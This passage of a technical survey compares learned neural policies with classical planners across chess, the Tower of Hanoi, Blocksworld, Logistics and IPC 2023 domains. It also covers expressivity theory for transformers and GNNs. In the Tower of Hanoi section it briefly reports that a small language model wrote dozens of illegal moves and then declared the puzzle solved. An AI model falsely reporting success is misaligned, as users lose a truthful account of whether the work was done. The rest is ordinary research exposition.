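The table compares this transformer with engines from the same study. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero learned by playing against themselves and normally combine a network with tree search. Their policy networks suggest moves, and their value networks evaluate positions. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 91 percent.

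| Player | Searches during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

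The transformer solves almost as many chess puzzles as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't simply have memorized them. It also reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess. But it is 412 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data, and would score only about 9 percent against that version. Comparing Leela with and without search isolates the effect of search better, because the networks stay the same, and search still adds at least 440 points.

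It is unclear whether a larger transformer would close the gap. Going from 136 to 270 million parameters raised puzzle accuracy by less than one point. In a smaller test with a fixed number of parameters, 32 layers did no better than 16.

The chess network receives the current board but not the earlier moves, so it cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. Its training labels also give every forced win the same value of 100 percent. A move that wins in three and a move that wins in five therefore look equally good, and the network may switch between winning plans without finishing one. To avoid this, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among the top moves in clearly won positions, so their results from full games depend partly on search.

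Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that a transformer of the same size still chose legal moves in unusual positions. But in Chess960, where the pieces start in a random arrangement, it played worse than programs that search.

### Look-ahead in a single pass

You can't tell from a good move alone whether a network looked ahead or recognized a familiar pattern. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's policy network, a transformer with 15 layers and a separate vector for each square. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

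In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed a detail of the position, ran the network again, and copied the vector of a single square from this second run into the first. Across all puzzles, replacing the vector of the square where White's second move lands had a large effect. In layer 10, the average effect would reduce a 50 percent probability of the correct move to 13 percent. The effect was much smaller for nearly all other squares.

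The researchers also found a component in layer 12 that passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. Removing this connection, out of about 1.5 million, would lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted White's move after next from the network's internal vectors with 92 percent accuracy.

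These results show look-ahead along one good line of play, in puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and along several lines of play, though this depends heavily on the position. With about 30 legal moves per turn, there are about 22 billion sequences of seven moves, far too many to examine individually in one pass, so the network must rely on learned patterns to pick out a few.

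Even when a network finds the correct move by looking ahead, it may output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's policy network would choose if its later layers were skipped. In 8,648 puzzles, the move from an intermediate layer was correct but the final move was wrong. By comparison, the network solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same selection criteria. Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and the final layers usually replaced them with a quieter move. Pushing the network's internal vectors away from safe play recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions.

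A lack of expressive power cannot explain these errors, since the network had already computed the right move. Cutting off the last layers wouldn't help, because the network plays much worse overall without them. But in 97 percent of these puzzles, Leela's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose, so comparing the two positions would have corrected the mistake. This is one reason even a little search helps a strong policy.

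### What written steps add

A language model that answers immediately also computes its answer with a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer limited in this way, if its numbers have logarithmic precision, can only compute functions in TC0, the class of constant-depth circuits with majority gates. Writing intermediate steps changes this because each symbol the model writes becomes part of its input. Writing a thousand symbols takes a thousand passes through the network, and each pass can use the results of earlier ones.

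In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that what a fixed-depth transformer can compute depends on how many reasoning steps it may write. A number of steps logarithmic in the input length adds little. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, so it can track parity or whether a lamp is on after earlier actions have switched it on and off. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

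In the same year, Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma proved a closely related result, that a fixed-depth transformer can compute anything a circuit with T gates can compute if it writes out roughly T steps. The transformer writes the output of one gate at a time. Suppose the first gate is "x1 and x2", the second is "not the first gate", and the third is "the second gate or x3". If x1 and x2 are true and x3 is false, the model writes 1, 0, 0. For each symbol, it only has to look up one or two earlier values and apply one logical operation. Feng and Zhong's circuit environment has a P-complete value function, which fixed-depth networks probably cannot compute in one pass. A model that writes down the gates' outputs can compute it in one step per gate.

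More layers also help, as they do with graph connectivity. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) study transformers that repeat their layers. If the number of repetitions is a power of log n and the input has enough blank symbols as working space, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in NC, which many processors can solve quickly in parallel. Circuit evaluation is probably not in NC, so a long written calculation can probably solve problems that this kind of repetition cannot.

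The theorem about small, fast policies still holds. If a model of polynomial size writes polynomially many symbols before each action, a circuit of polynomial size can do the whole calculation, so the 3SAT proof covers the model as a possible policy U_n. Li and colleagues showed that transformers that write polynomially many steps compute exactly the functions in P/poly, if their weights may differ for each input length. Such transformers could therefore choose the right action in every 3SAT instance only if NP were contained in P/poly.

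To get past this limit, the model would have to write more than polynomially many steps on some instances, for example by trying every assignment. It would then no longer be fast and would be doing a planner's work. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) similarly describes written reasoning as a depth-first search. The model applies a sequence of skills to an imagined state, writes down the result, and tries other sequences until it finds a valid plan. An agent that does this before each action is not reactive, even if the environment receives only the action.

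### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A model may be able to represent a procedure and still fail to write it out correctly. This distinction was central to a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapses on large enough puzzles. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver must move disks of different sizes from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks.

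The plan is long, but each move is easy to find. Each disk gets a target peg, starting with the largest disk, whose target is the peg where it has to end up. If a disk is already on its target, the next smaller disk has the same target. If not, the next smaller disk has to get out of the way, so its target is the third peg. Once every disk has a target, the smallest disk that is not on its target moves there. With three disks on peg A and C as the goal, the targets are C for the largest disk, B for the middle one and C for the smallest, so the smallest moves to C. In the next state the smallest disk is on its target, so the middle one moves to B.

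This rule is a reactive policy that gives a shortest solution from any legal position. TC0 circuits can carry out the whole scan because each disk either keeps the current target or swaps it for another, and these circuits can combine any number of swaps among three pegs. A network with a fixed number of layers could therefore represent the policy for any number of disks.

The test required a complete list of moves, which is harder. The model also has to keep track of the disks, because it isn't shown the new state after each move. A single mistake can invalidate the list. If a model gets each move right with probability 99.9 percent, and the errors are independent, it completes all 1,023 moves in about 36 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per move, it succeeds about once in 29,000 attempts.

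*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, wrote the first 22 of the 127 moves for seven disks correctly. Its 23rd was an illegal move of disk 5, whereas the shortest solution moves the smallest disk on every odd-numbered move. The model then wrote 40 more invalid moves and stated that the puzzle was solved.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the original tests confused carrying out a procedure with the difficulty of finding a solution. In a preliminary test, several models wrote programs that print the 32,767-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, with very high accuracy and in fewer than 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models could state the procedure, but not that they could have discovered it, since the program is a standard textbook exercise, or that they could carry it out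 themselves, since a computer runs the program.

In a reply to its critics, *The Illusion of Thinking* addressed the objection that models fail because they choose each word partly at random, which makes a mistake likely in a long answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed from eight disks on, a puzzle of 255 moves, when this randomness was switched off, but solved 18.2 percent of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed only at nine disks when it was on. Random word choice is therefore not the main cause. Errors could still accumulate over a long list of moves, though, because a model can make occasional mistakes even without randomness.

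Failures on shorter puzzles are better evidence that length is not the whole problem. Models also failed at River Crossing with 11 moves and at Checker Jumping with 24. In River Crossing, people have to cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be together, so finding a safe next move can require looking ahead. An 11-move answer is quick to write out, and a puzzle of this size is small enough to search by hand, so neither the amount of writing nor the limits on polynomial computation explain the failure. The models probably had not learned to search reliably, although their written steps gave them the means to do so.

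## Learned policies and planners on the same problems

Suppose a learned policy solves 90 of 100 Blocksworld instances and LAMA solves 80. Which program is more useful depends on what each was given beforehand. Training the policy is worthwhile only if there are enough Blocksworld instances to use it on. LAMA needs no training and can also run on Logistics, where the Blocksworld policy is useless.

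More time can also help a planner find a plan, if it doesn't run out of memory first, but more time doesn't help a greedy policy stuck in a loop. Coverage ignores plan length, so a plan of 1,000 actions counts as much as one of 20. Comparing plan lengths can also mislead if the test uses LAMA's first plan, which LAMA would normally go on to improve.

Most of the policies below still use the true action rules at test time, to list the legal moves or generate successor states. Researchers often also forbid the policy from revisiting states, as in the earlier GNN tests.

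### Six domains out of ten

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, set a stricter standard than beating a planner. They wanted policies that solve close to 100 percent of larger instances, and an explanation wherever this failed. (The study first appeared at a conference in 2023.)

They used the relational GNN with 30 layers. For each legal move, it compares every object's vector before and after the move and computes a probability for the move. The same network also estimates V, the number of steps left. When training tries a move from s to s′, it computes

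δ = 1 + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is 0.999. If δ is positive, the move turned out worse than V predicted, and training makes it less likely. In the clear(x) example, the initial state has the value 6 and its two successors have the values 5 and 7. Ignoring γ, lifting c gives δ = 0 and picking up d gives δ = 2, so training makes picking up d less likely. It also adjusts V to bring δ closer to zero.

One version of the method, which updates the network on all successors at once, solved all 147 test problems in six domains: Blocksworld with one tower, Blocksworld with several towers, Delivery, Gripper, Miconic and VisitAll. The table shows the results for the other four domains.

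| Domain | Solved | Explanation in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 11 of 14 | needs C3, and shortest plans are NP-hard to find |
| Logistics | 8 of 22 | needs C3, and shortest plans are NP-hard to find |
| Reward (collect rewards in a grid with obstacles) | 12 of 15 | the nearest reward may be too far away for 30 layers |
| Spanner (collect spanners, then tighten nuts) | 15 of 22 | training rarely samples dead ends |

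In these tests, the policy could not return to states it had already visited. In Logistics, its plans for the 8 problems it solved were 64 times as long as necessary, so it was mostly wandering.

Ståhlberg and colleagues then tested their explanation for Logistics by removing the two obstacles one at a time. They first added a derived atom indicating whether a package is in the right city, information that a C2 network cannot compute. The policy then solved 91 percent of the problems, but its plans were still about 4.5 times as long as optimal. Next, they changed the training objective from reaching the goal in few steps to reaching it without entering a cycle. With both changes, the policy solved every problem, and its plans were 11 percent longer than optimal. Limited expressive power therefore accounted for most of the failures, but not for the long plans that remained after the first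 change.

Spanner is different, because C2 features are enough to recognize its dead ends. When Ståhlberg and colleagues computed the values of the training states exactly instead of estimating them with a network, the policy solved all 22 problems. This suggests that the failures with estimated values came from training.

### Why shortest plans get in the way

A small Blocksworld problem shows the conflict between optimality and generality. Suppose a is on d and c is on b, and the goal is to have a on b and c on d. Each block is in the other's way, so neither can move directly to its final place. A shortest plan puts a on the table, moves c onto d and then moves a onto b, which takes six actions. The simple policy that first puts every block on the table takes eight.

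With more blocks, there can be many such circles, and they can overlap, so moving one well-chosen block can break several at once. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard because the plan has to break all the circles with as few extra moves as possible.

A network that learns exact distances may find a pattern that works for up to seven blocks, but probably no compact pattern works for every number of blocks. A network that only has to reach the goal can learn the simple policy instead. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which the looser training objective gave better results on Blocksworld.

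Policy-gradient training aimed at shortest plans and still produced perfect coverage in Blocksworld, which Ståhlberg and colleagues call unexpected. On the 16 single-tower problems that an optimal planner solved within ten minutes, the policy's plans had 476 actions in total, exactly the minimum. These results seem to conflict with the NP-hardness of finding shortest plans, but NP-hardness concerns the worst case as instances grow, and these problems had at most 17 blocks (20 in the version with several towers). Instances of that size may contain few overlapping circles. The policy also doesn't have to get the distances right. When Ståhlberg and colleagues chose moves by the estimated distances instead of the probabilities, the program failed on three problems with only eight blocks.

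### Learning from goals reached by accident

The policy-gradient method samples states from instances small enough to expand completely, with at most 200,000 transitions. In larger instances, an agent that explores at random almost never reaches the goal, so it has nothing to learn from. *Hindsight experience replay*, an older reinforcement learning technique, addresses this by changing the goal after the attempt. If the agent misses its goal but reaches another state, training treats the attempt as a success at reaching that state.

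*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) adapted this to goals made of atoms. Suppose the goal is a tower with b1 on b2, b2 on b3, and b3 on b4. The *propositional* version finds the largest part of the goal that the agent achieved, such as b2 on b3. The *lifted* version replaces the blocks with variables, so any tower of three blocks counts as practice for building towers. As the agent improves, it achieves larger parts of the goal, so the training tasks become harder without anyone ordering them by difficulty.

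For each domain, Ståhlberg and Geffner trained ten 100-layer networks per method and chose one by its results on validation problems. The test instances were larger than the training instances. In Blocksworld, for example, training instances had up to 14 blocks and test instances had 20 to 50. The table gives the number of instances solved out of 100.

| Domain | Propositional | Lifted | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
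| Blocksworld | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gripper | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Miconic | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spanner | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 100 | 56 | 24 |
| Childsnack without allergies | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| VisitAll | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward | 72 | 58 | 99 |
| Delivery | 11 | 12 | 99 |
| Hiking | 0 | 0 | 26 |

Ståhlberg and Geffner report that the propositional version solved 82.4 percent of instances and LAMA 80.8 percent. These totals count five domains twice, because they also trained networks for those domains without the largest training instances. Counting each domain once gives 77.1 percent for the policies and 71.3 percent for LAMA. Without the Spanner domain, LAMA leads, solving 713 of the remaining 900 instances while the policies solve 671.

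LAMA probably fails in Spanner because its FF heuristic ignores the facts that actions delete. In Spanner, a man walks down a one-way corridor, picks up single-use spanners on the way and tightens nuts at the end. In the heuristic's simplified problem, he never leaves a place he has been, and one spanner can tighten every nut. Walking past the spanners therefore looks like progress. A policy avoids this mistake with the simple rule of picking up every spanner before moving on.

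In Delivery, a truck that can carry one package at a time has to bring all the packages to the same place. Random exploration sometimes delivers one package but hardly ever two in the same attempt, so most networks learned to deliver one and stop. In Hiking, useful attempts were too rare for the networks to learn anything. Limited expressive power seems unlikely to explain either failure, since Ståhlberg and Geffner chose domains where C2 can distinguish all states that really differ.

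Changing the goal after an attempt can also reinforce mistakes. In Childsnack, an agent that uses up the gluten-free ingredients too early can no longer feed every child. Training relabels this attempt as a success at feeding some of them, so nothing in the example marks the early use of those ingredients as a mistake. The score of 100 is from the best of ten networks, and Ståhlberg and Geffner still consider the domain problematic.

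On problems that both the policies and the planners solve, the policies often find much shorter plans. In Blocksworld, the lifted version's plans averaged 97 actions, compared with 233 for LAMA's first plans. The lifted version can also learn on problems whose goal is a single atom. In a maze whose shortest solution took about 65 steps, ten propositional runs totaling 120 hours of training never reached the goal, while the lifted version learned to solve every test maze.

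### Searching a little before each decision

The learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition is a harder test. It gives programs training instances from ten domains, then tests them on much larger instances. Each domain has 90 test instances, divided equally into easy, medium and hard. The largest Blocksworld instance has 488 blocks. In the largest Childsnack instance, 47 million actions are possible in the initial state, and listing them can take ten minutes.

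LAMA, the usual baseline, solves 586 of the 900 instances when it has an hour and 90 GB of memory for each. Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* that only one earlier learned system had solved more. That system solved 589 with half the time and less memory, but it used its network as a heuristic inside a conventional search.

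Their own system combines a policy with a very limited search called Iterated Width (IW). If a truck in a 10 × 10 grid has to deliver five packages to one cell, carrying one at a time, the problem has about 600 atoms, such as "the truck is at cell 37", but about a trillion states. IW(1), the simplest version, searches breadth-first from the current state and uses *novelty pruning*, which keeps a new state only if it makes some atom true that was false in every state generated earlier in the same search.

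The empty truck can drive to every cell, because each new position is a new atom. It can also pick up package 1, because "package 1 is in the truck" is new. But if it then drives on with the package, it only reaches cells the empty truck has already reached, so IW(1) discards those states. The search keeps at most one state per atom, about 600 in all, including one where package 1 is in the truck. In a second search from that state, the truck can carry the package to any cell and unload it, because the package's new position is a new atom. So each package takes two searches, however large the grid is.

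After each search, the network scores every state that the search kept, and the program jumps to the best one by carrying out the whole sequence of actions that leads to it. It then searches again from there and never backtracks over a jump. Like BOOTS, the system uses a short search to make the network's task easier, so it isn't strictly a reactive policy.

### Why jumps help with C3

In Logistics, a policy that chooses single actions has to detect when a truck has reached the goal location of a package inside it. This condition involves three objects (the truck, the package and the location), and a C2 network cannot always detect it. A jump can include both the drive and the unloading, so that it ends with the package at its goal, and the network's input marks that goal atom as achieved. The search handles the states in between, so the network never has to evaluate them.

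Aichmüller and colleagues also changed how the network receives the candidate states. The older input describes each state separately and in full, while the new one puts all of them into a single graph and lists only the atoms that each adds or deletes. This cut the memory needed for training from more than 24 GB to at most 4 GB. The table shows the effects of the two changes separately in three domains that need more than C2, with 100 test instances each.

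| Domain | Single actions, new input | Jumps, older input | Jumps, new input | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Logistics | 70 | 0 | 97 | 100 |
| Satellite | 54 | 26 | 100 | 100 |

In Grid, the jumps alone are enough. In Logistics and Satellite, they help only when combined with the new input, so the argument about three objects explains only part of the improvement.

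Plain IW(1) becomes too slow in very large instances. With 488 blocks, there are 237,656 possible atoms of the form on(x,y). Aichmüller and colleagues therefore relaxed the test for novelty. A state with x on y now counts as new only if x has not yet been on any block or no block has yet been on y, which leaves 976 possibilities. Atoms in the goal keep their exact form, so the search doesn't discard a state that achieves one. The relaxed search can miss goals that IW(1) would have found, but it raised the number of hard Blocksworld instances solved from 5 of 30 to all 30.

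### Where LAMA still wins

The table compares policies with LAMA on the competition's test set. Both policies use the new input, and the jumps use the relaxed search.

| Domain (90 instances each) | Single actions | Jumps | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 76 | 90 | 57 |
| Miconic | 84 | 90 | 90 |
| Spanner | 73 | 90 | 30 |
| Satellite | 55 | 88 | 90 |
| Transport | 74 | 86 | 72 |
| Ferry | 64 | 80 | 74 |
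| Rovers | 43 | 67 | 78 |
| Childsnack | 59 | 64 | 36 |
| Sokoban | 14 | 13 | 44 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total (900) | 542 | 668 | 586 |

The policy with jumps solved 82 more instances than LAMA, 60 of them in Spanner. On a second benchmark of 1,576 instances in eleven other test sets, the policy solved 1,570 and LAMA 1,437. The policy's whole lead there comes from Gold Miner, since on the other ten sets LAMA solved 1,215 of 1,217 instances and the policy 1,211. These totals depend heavily on which domains a benchmark includes.

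Aichmüller and colleagues trained five networks per domain for up to twelve hours each, which is up to 40 minutes of training for each of the domain's 90 test instances. At test time, each instance had a separate limit of one hour. They also tested five saved versions of the networks and reported the best result, which favours the policies.

LAMA is ahead in Satellite, Rovers, Sokoban and Floortile. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute the Sokoban result to the puzzle being PSPACE-complete. But the policy also failed on 17 of the 30 easy instances, all of which LAMA solved. PSPACE-completeness is a worst-case result, so it doesn't explain failures on easy instances. The DRC's results also show that a network can do well on at least some kinds of Sokoban level.

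In Floortile, robots paint a floor and can't step on tiles they have painted, so one wrong move can prevent them from finishing. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute the difficulty to training, because failed attempts rarely contain a useful partial success. Other recent work supports this explanation.

### Rules that mark where search is necessary

In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) had a language model write policies as explicit rules. For each domain, they gave the model the action schemas and the source code of the instance generator. The model proposed a policy, automatic checks tested it for mistakes, and a second copy of the model searched for instances on which the policy failed.

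The policies may remember a few objects and keep track of which phase of the task they are in. Most of their rules involve no search, but a *choose* rule marks a point where the program may have to try several objects. In Sokoban, if the program chooses the wrong box in simulation, it returns to the choose rule and tries another.

Some rule of this kind is necessary, because a search-free policy that used quickly computed features and solved every solvable instance would decide in polynomial time whether an instance has a solution. If that question is NP-hard for a domain, no such policy exists unless P = NP. This result relies on a weaker assumption than the 3SAT theorem about universal plans does, because a general policy is a single program for all problem sizes.

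Of the 43 policies, 32 contain no choose rules. One of these is an eleven-rule policy for the competition's version of Floortile, and the automatic checks proved it correct on 339 training tasks. This suggests that the network scored zero in Floortile more because of its training than because the domain requires search.

With these policies, the program solved 1,709 of 1,890 test tasks, including the 900 from the competition. This is more than LAMA solved, and most tasks took less than a second and less than 100 MiB of memory. Writing a policy usually cost $1 to $5 in model fees, though one for a version of Sokoban cost $73, the most of any. However, LAMA is not given the instance generator, and the language model may have been trained on text about these standard domains.

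Drexler and colleagues accept only policies that a formal test shows always terminate. They prove that every policy that passes this test produces plans of polynomial length. Tower of Hanoi solutions grow exponentially with the number of disks, so the test rules out any policy that solves the puzzle for every number of disks, even though a simple rule can find each next move.

### Domains the network has never seen

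The networks discussed so far have a separate set of weights for each predicate. A network trained on Blocksworld has weights for "on" but none for "in", so it cannot run on Logistics. In *GADAR*, Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026) wanted a policy that takes the domain description as part of its input and can choose actions in domains it has never seen.

One approach is to build a *lifted* graph, which has nodes for the objects, the current atoms, the goal and the action schemas, but none for concrete actions. As Mangannavar and colleagues point out, Chen, Thiébaux and Trevizan proved in 2024 that message passing over such a graph cannot compute even h-add, a standard planning heuristic. Like the FF heuristic, h-add ignores deletions. An atom that is already true costs 0. Any other atom costs 1 plus the lowest total precondition cost among the actions that add it. The value of h-add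 is the total cost of the goal atoms.

Message passing cannot tell the two delivery states from earlier apart, even though their h-add values differ. In state A, both trucks are already at their packages' goals, so each package needs one unloading and h-add is 2. In state B, each truck must drive first, so each package needs two actions and h-add is 4. Adding nodes for the schemas doesn't help, because the schemas are the same in both states. A planner avoids this problem because it first fills in the schemas with objects, which gives it a separate entry for unloading p1 from t1 at l1.

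GADAR adds information about concrete actions back into the graph. If a legal action would achieve an open goal atom, for example, the graph connects the action's objects to that atom, which is enough to distinguish A from B. GADAR also describes each predicate by its role instead of its name. For example, picking up a ball in Gripper makes it possible to drop it, just as boarding a passenger in Miconic makes it possible to let them out. GADAR also adds edges between each effect and the preconditions it satisfies, and labels each schema with the number of such links between it and the goal.

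Mangannavar and colleagues trained on seven domains at a time and tested on the eighth. The table gives the percentage of large test instances solved. The last column is the average for GADAR networks trained on the test domain.

| Domain | Random legal moves | GADAR, domain unseen | GADAR, domain in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisitAll | 6.0 | 68.0 | 81.1 |
| Spanner | 13.8 | 29.2 | 47.9 |
| Blocksworld | 0.2 | 23.0 | 74.6 |
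| Rovers | 5.2 | 19.6 | 9.0 |
| Miconic | 1.1 | 19.0 | 61.9 |
| Grid | 0.0 | 12.1 | 94.6 |
| Gripper | 0.0 | 6.0 | 94.5 |
| Logistics | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Average | 3.3 | 22.6 | 58.3 |

GADAR beats random moves in every unseen domain, so some of what it learned transfers. It solved 22.6 percent of the problems, while a version without the links between effects and preconditions, the edges for achieved goals and the labels for distance solved only 0.6 percent, although it too received the full domain description. But GADAR's result is still far below what domain-independent planners achieve. A version of LAMA produced the training plans for all eight domains from their descriptions alone, though on smaller instances.

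Mangannavar and colleagues suspect that GADAR struggles in Logistics because it ignores names. Loading a truck and loading a plane have the same structure, so the network may not be able to tell them apart, though often only one of them helps. Training on Logistics doesn't solve this, which suggests a limit of the representation. Gripper is harder to explain, because it shares its basic structure with Miconic and GADAR solves 94.5 percent of it after training. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between domains may be due to chance.

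### Frontier language models

A language model can also read the description of an unfamiliar domain, and the largest ones now plan much better than GADAR. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, since updated with results for Gemini 3.1 Pro) tested models on eight domains from the 2023 learning track. Its main baseline was Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's satisficing track. On the standard descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the competition's winners, and GPT-5 was competitive with them.

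The paper also tested obfuscated descriptions, to see how much the models depend on familiar words such as "truck" and "unload". Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive with the winning planners on these, so its success probably doesn't come only from recognizing the names of well-known domains.

Some of the models' valid plans have several hundred steps, which is hard to reconcile with the idea, seemingly supported by the early Tower of Hanoi tests, that language models inevitably lose track of the state in long plans. Performance still depends heavily on size and training. In a table of low-scoring models in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025), Gemma 4 12B, a much smaller model, solved between 0 and 8 percent of Blocksworld tasks, depending on the prompt.

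A reasoning model can compute for a long time before it outputs a plan, so these results are not evidence about reactive policies. According to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, earlier reasoning models used far more computation than classical planners and still didn't match them. A language model also lacks LAMA's guarantee of completeness. However, a simple program can check whether a proposed plan is valid by applying its actions one at a time, so a user does not have to trust the model.

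## What the limits mean outside the training distribution

A policy's benchmark score is an estimate of how well it will do on new problems from the same source. People who want to use the policy often have other problems in mind, with more objects, longer plans or unusual arrangements. The limits on what networks can express suggest an argument for expecting trouble there:

1. In some domains, no setting of a given network's weights produces the correct policy.
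2. The network can still fit its training instances with a substitute that agrees with the correct policy on them.
3. Good results on the training instances, or on new ones like them, therefore don't reveal the substitute.
4. Larger or different instances contain states where the substitute chooses wrongly.

If all four premises hold, success in training does not predict success elsewhere.

The first premise has been proved for some combinations of network and domain and is false for others. For example, a three-layer network cannot choose between two roads of five locations, but a simple network can represent a perfect policy for Gripper.

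The second premise is often true. The same three-layer network can be perfect on roads of up to four locations, and the transformers that checked Colors plans were almost perfect at the training length despite the FlipFlop problem. But if the training data contain two states that need different outputs but that the network cannot distinguish, the training error stays high and the designer can notice the problem. This happened when Chen trained a GNN on two such states.

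A network that can express the correct policy may still learn a substitute, such as one that counts blocks only up to nine. A limit on what the network can express makes the problem worse because training on larger instances won't remove it.

The fourth premise is the least certain. Relational GNNs do well in Blocksworld although they cannot distinguish some symmetric states, probably because random instances rarely contain such states. How often they come up depends on who or what chooses the instances, and an opponent can choose instances that contain them often.

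The argument is a good reason not to rely on training results alone. But if a policy fails on large instances, an expressive limit is only one of the possible explanations.

### Four causes and a test for each

| Cause | Test | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The network cannot express the policy | Train it only on the failing cases, then add the missing feature to its input | The error stays high without the feature and falls with it |
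| Training did not select the right policy | Keep the network, data and objective, and compare other training runs or saved versions | Some of them succeed |
| The training data lacked the relevant cases | Add such cases, then test on new ones of the same kind | The network solves the new ones |
| Training had the wrong objective | Keep the network and the training states, and change what training rewards | Success rises |

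Several causes can be present at once. In Logistics, policy-gradient training needed both a derived atom and a different objective.

The tests are more informative when the network succeeds, because learning the failing cases shows that some setting of its weights can handle them. A failure may only mean that training went wrong, as it did when Xu and colleagues trained language models directly on longer paths.

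Adding a feature has a similar weakness, because the network might have been able to compute the feature but never learned to. Only a proof, like the one for the two delivery states, can show that no setting of the weights would work. The test for missing data must use new cases because a large network can memorize the ones it was trained on.

### Slips and systematic errors

Suppose a policy has an independent 1 percent chance of making an unrecoverable error at each step. It completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If it can start again after a failure, it succeeds within three attempts about 75 percent of the time and within ten attempts about 99 percent of the time.

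Suppose a second policy never slips but confuses two states that need different actions. If 63 percent of the instances contain the state where it chooses wrongly, it also scores 37 percent. It fails on the same instances every time, so ten attempts still give 37 percent. A single average over many instances cannot distinguish these two policies, even though the first is far more useful.

Repeating each instance can separate them if the policy or the environment is random. If both are deterministic, a repeat only reproduces the first run, so the tester has to vary the instance slightly or retrain the network from different starting weights.

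A policy can sometimes recover from a systematic error. Choosing at random in the states it cannot tell apart can help, as it did for the robot in the corridor, and so can a rule against returning to earlier states. Neither helps if the first wrong move cannot be undone.

### How success changes with size

Most studies of learned policies report coverage on a fixed test set, which gives little information about where a policy starts to fail. The 2023 competition has large gaps between its instance sizes and few instances of each size, so average coverage at a given size is mostly either 0 or 100 percent. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) generated as many random instances of each size as they needed for a reliable estimate. Their plot for a Blocksworld policy shows coverage declining with size, which is not visible in the competition data.

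Gros and colleagues also studied how to choose the final policy. Training produces a new version of the network after each pass through the data, and researchers usually keep the version that does best on a fixed set of validation instances. Once several versions solve the whole set, researchers can no longer use it to choose between them. Gros and colleagues instead tested each version on ten new instances of every size, starting just above the training sizes and continuing until coverage fell below 30 percent, and chose the version with the highest total coverage.

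The table gives the largest number of objects the chosen policy could handle before its coverage fell below a threshold and stayed there. "Prediction error" and "coverage" refer to two ways of choosing the policy using a fixed set.

| Domain | Fixed set, prediction error | Fixed set, coverage | Growing instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 56 | 24 | 59 |
| Ferry | 107 | 57 | 148 |
| Satellite | 25 | 27 | 32 |
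| Transport | 23 | 37 | 67 |
| Childsnack | 67 | 54 | 95 |
| Rovers | 15 | 27 | 32 |
| Gripper | 40 | 27 | 74 |
| VisitAll | 64 | 196 | 484 |
| Logistics | 13 | 15 | 29 |

All three policies in each row come from the same training run, so they share an architecture, training data and an objective. Someone who had kept only the Gripper policy that fails beyond 27 objects might have blamed the architecture, but the same run also produced one that reached 74. Selecting the better policy uses extra information because it requires running policies on larger instances, and it took about eight times as long as measuring coverage on a fixed set.

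Gros and colleagues left out Floortile because none of their networks solved any instance of it. Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) made progress on it by changing the objective in a follow-up with the same main title, *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*. They trained networks to predict the cost of reaching the goal after each legal action, which takes one pass through the network per state instead of one per successor. They trained on optimal plans from a conventional planner, which gave the correct cost for only one action in each state.

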